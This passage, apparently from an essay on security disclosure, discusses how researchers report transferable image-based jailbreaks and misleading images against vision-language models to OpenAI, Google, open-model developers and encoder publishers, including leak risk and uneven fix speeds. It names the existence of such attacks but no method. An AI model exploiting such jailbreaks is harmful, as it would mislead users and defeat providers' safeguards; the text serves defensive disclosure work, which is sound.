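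Both disclosure statements also focus on closed models. Rashid and Dasu also tested the open models Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, but name only OpenAI and Google as recipients of their disclosure. Liu and Lao explain why they didn't contact frontier providers, but don't say whether they told the developers of the four open models they tested. Although those developers couldn't have recalled the published weights, they could have warned users or tested the next version against the images.

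### When a flaw has many owners

Coordinated disclosure works best when one vendor can fix one product. The vendor prepares an update in private, and the researcher publishes once customers can install it. But a transferable image attack may affect several companies, and nobody may know how many. In the PHANTOM study, for example, one type of jailbreak worked on all six commercial models tested, from three companies.

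Telling more companies makes secrecy harder to maintain. Suppose, as an illustration, that each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking the details before the agreed date, independently of the others. With $m$ recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

or 5% for one recipient and 40% for ten. Telling only the biggest companies reduces that risk but leaves everyone else's customers unprotected when the details come out.

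Companies also fix the problem at different speeds. One might add an input filter within days, while another has to wait for its next round of training. Delaying publication until the slowest company is ready leaves the other companies' customers uninformed for months, but publishing as soon as the fastest is ready reveals a method that attackers can still use elsewhere. A company's fix can also reveal the attack before publication if people notice that its filter has started to block a certain kind of image and guess why.

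Responsibility is often unclear even within a single product. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, although Copilot uses such models, but its bounty covers third-party and open-source components that are part of the service. A researcher who finds that an image misleads Copilot may not know whether the cause is the model, an open-source library that shrinks the image, or Microsoft's own code. The safest course is to report the demonstrated effect to the company that runs the product, and to the model's developer too if the same image also misleads the model on its own.

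A flaw in an open vision encoder is harder still to deal with. Many products may contain copies of the encoder, some of them fine-tuned, and its publisher usually has no list of who uses them. The publisher may no longer maintain the encoder. Even if it trains a more robust version, each developer has to install that version and check that the language model still works with it. A researcher can notify the publisher and the best-known users, but many of the others will learn of the flaw only when it becomes public. An embargo helps them only if something they can use, such as a robust replacement or a set of test images, is ready on the day of publication.

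*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more general solution: standard forms for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. It cites jailbreaks that transfer between providers as a reason for urgency.

For image attacks, shared infrastructure would solve researchers' problem of finding the right contacts, and a standard form could require details that studies often omit, such as the exact model version and the number of failed attempts. But shared infrastructure wouldn't create a fix where none exists, and each company could still decide that a false answer is model behaviour rather than a vulnerability. A shared severity scale would help with these decisions, but the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks so far covers only cyberattacks.
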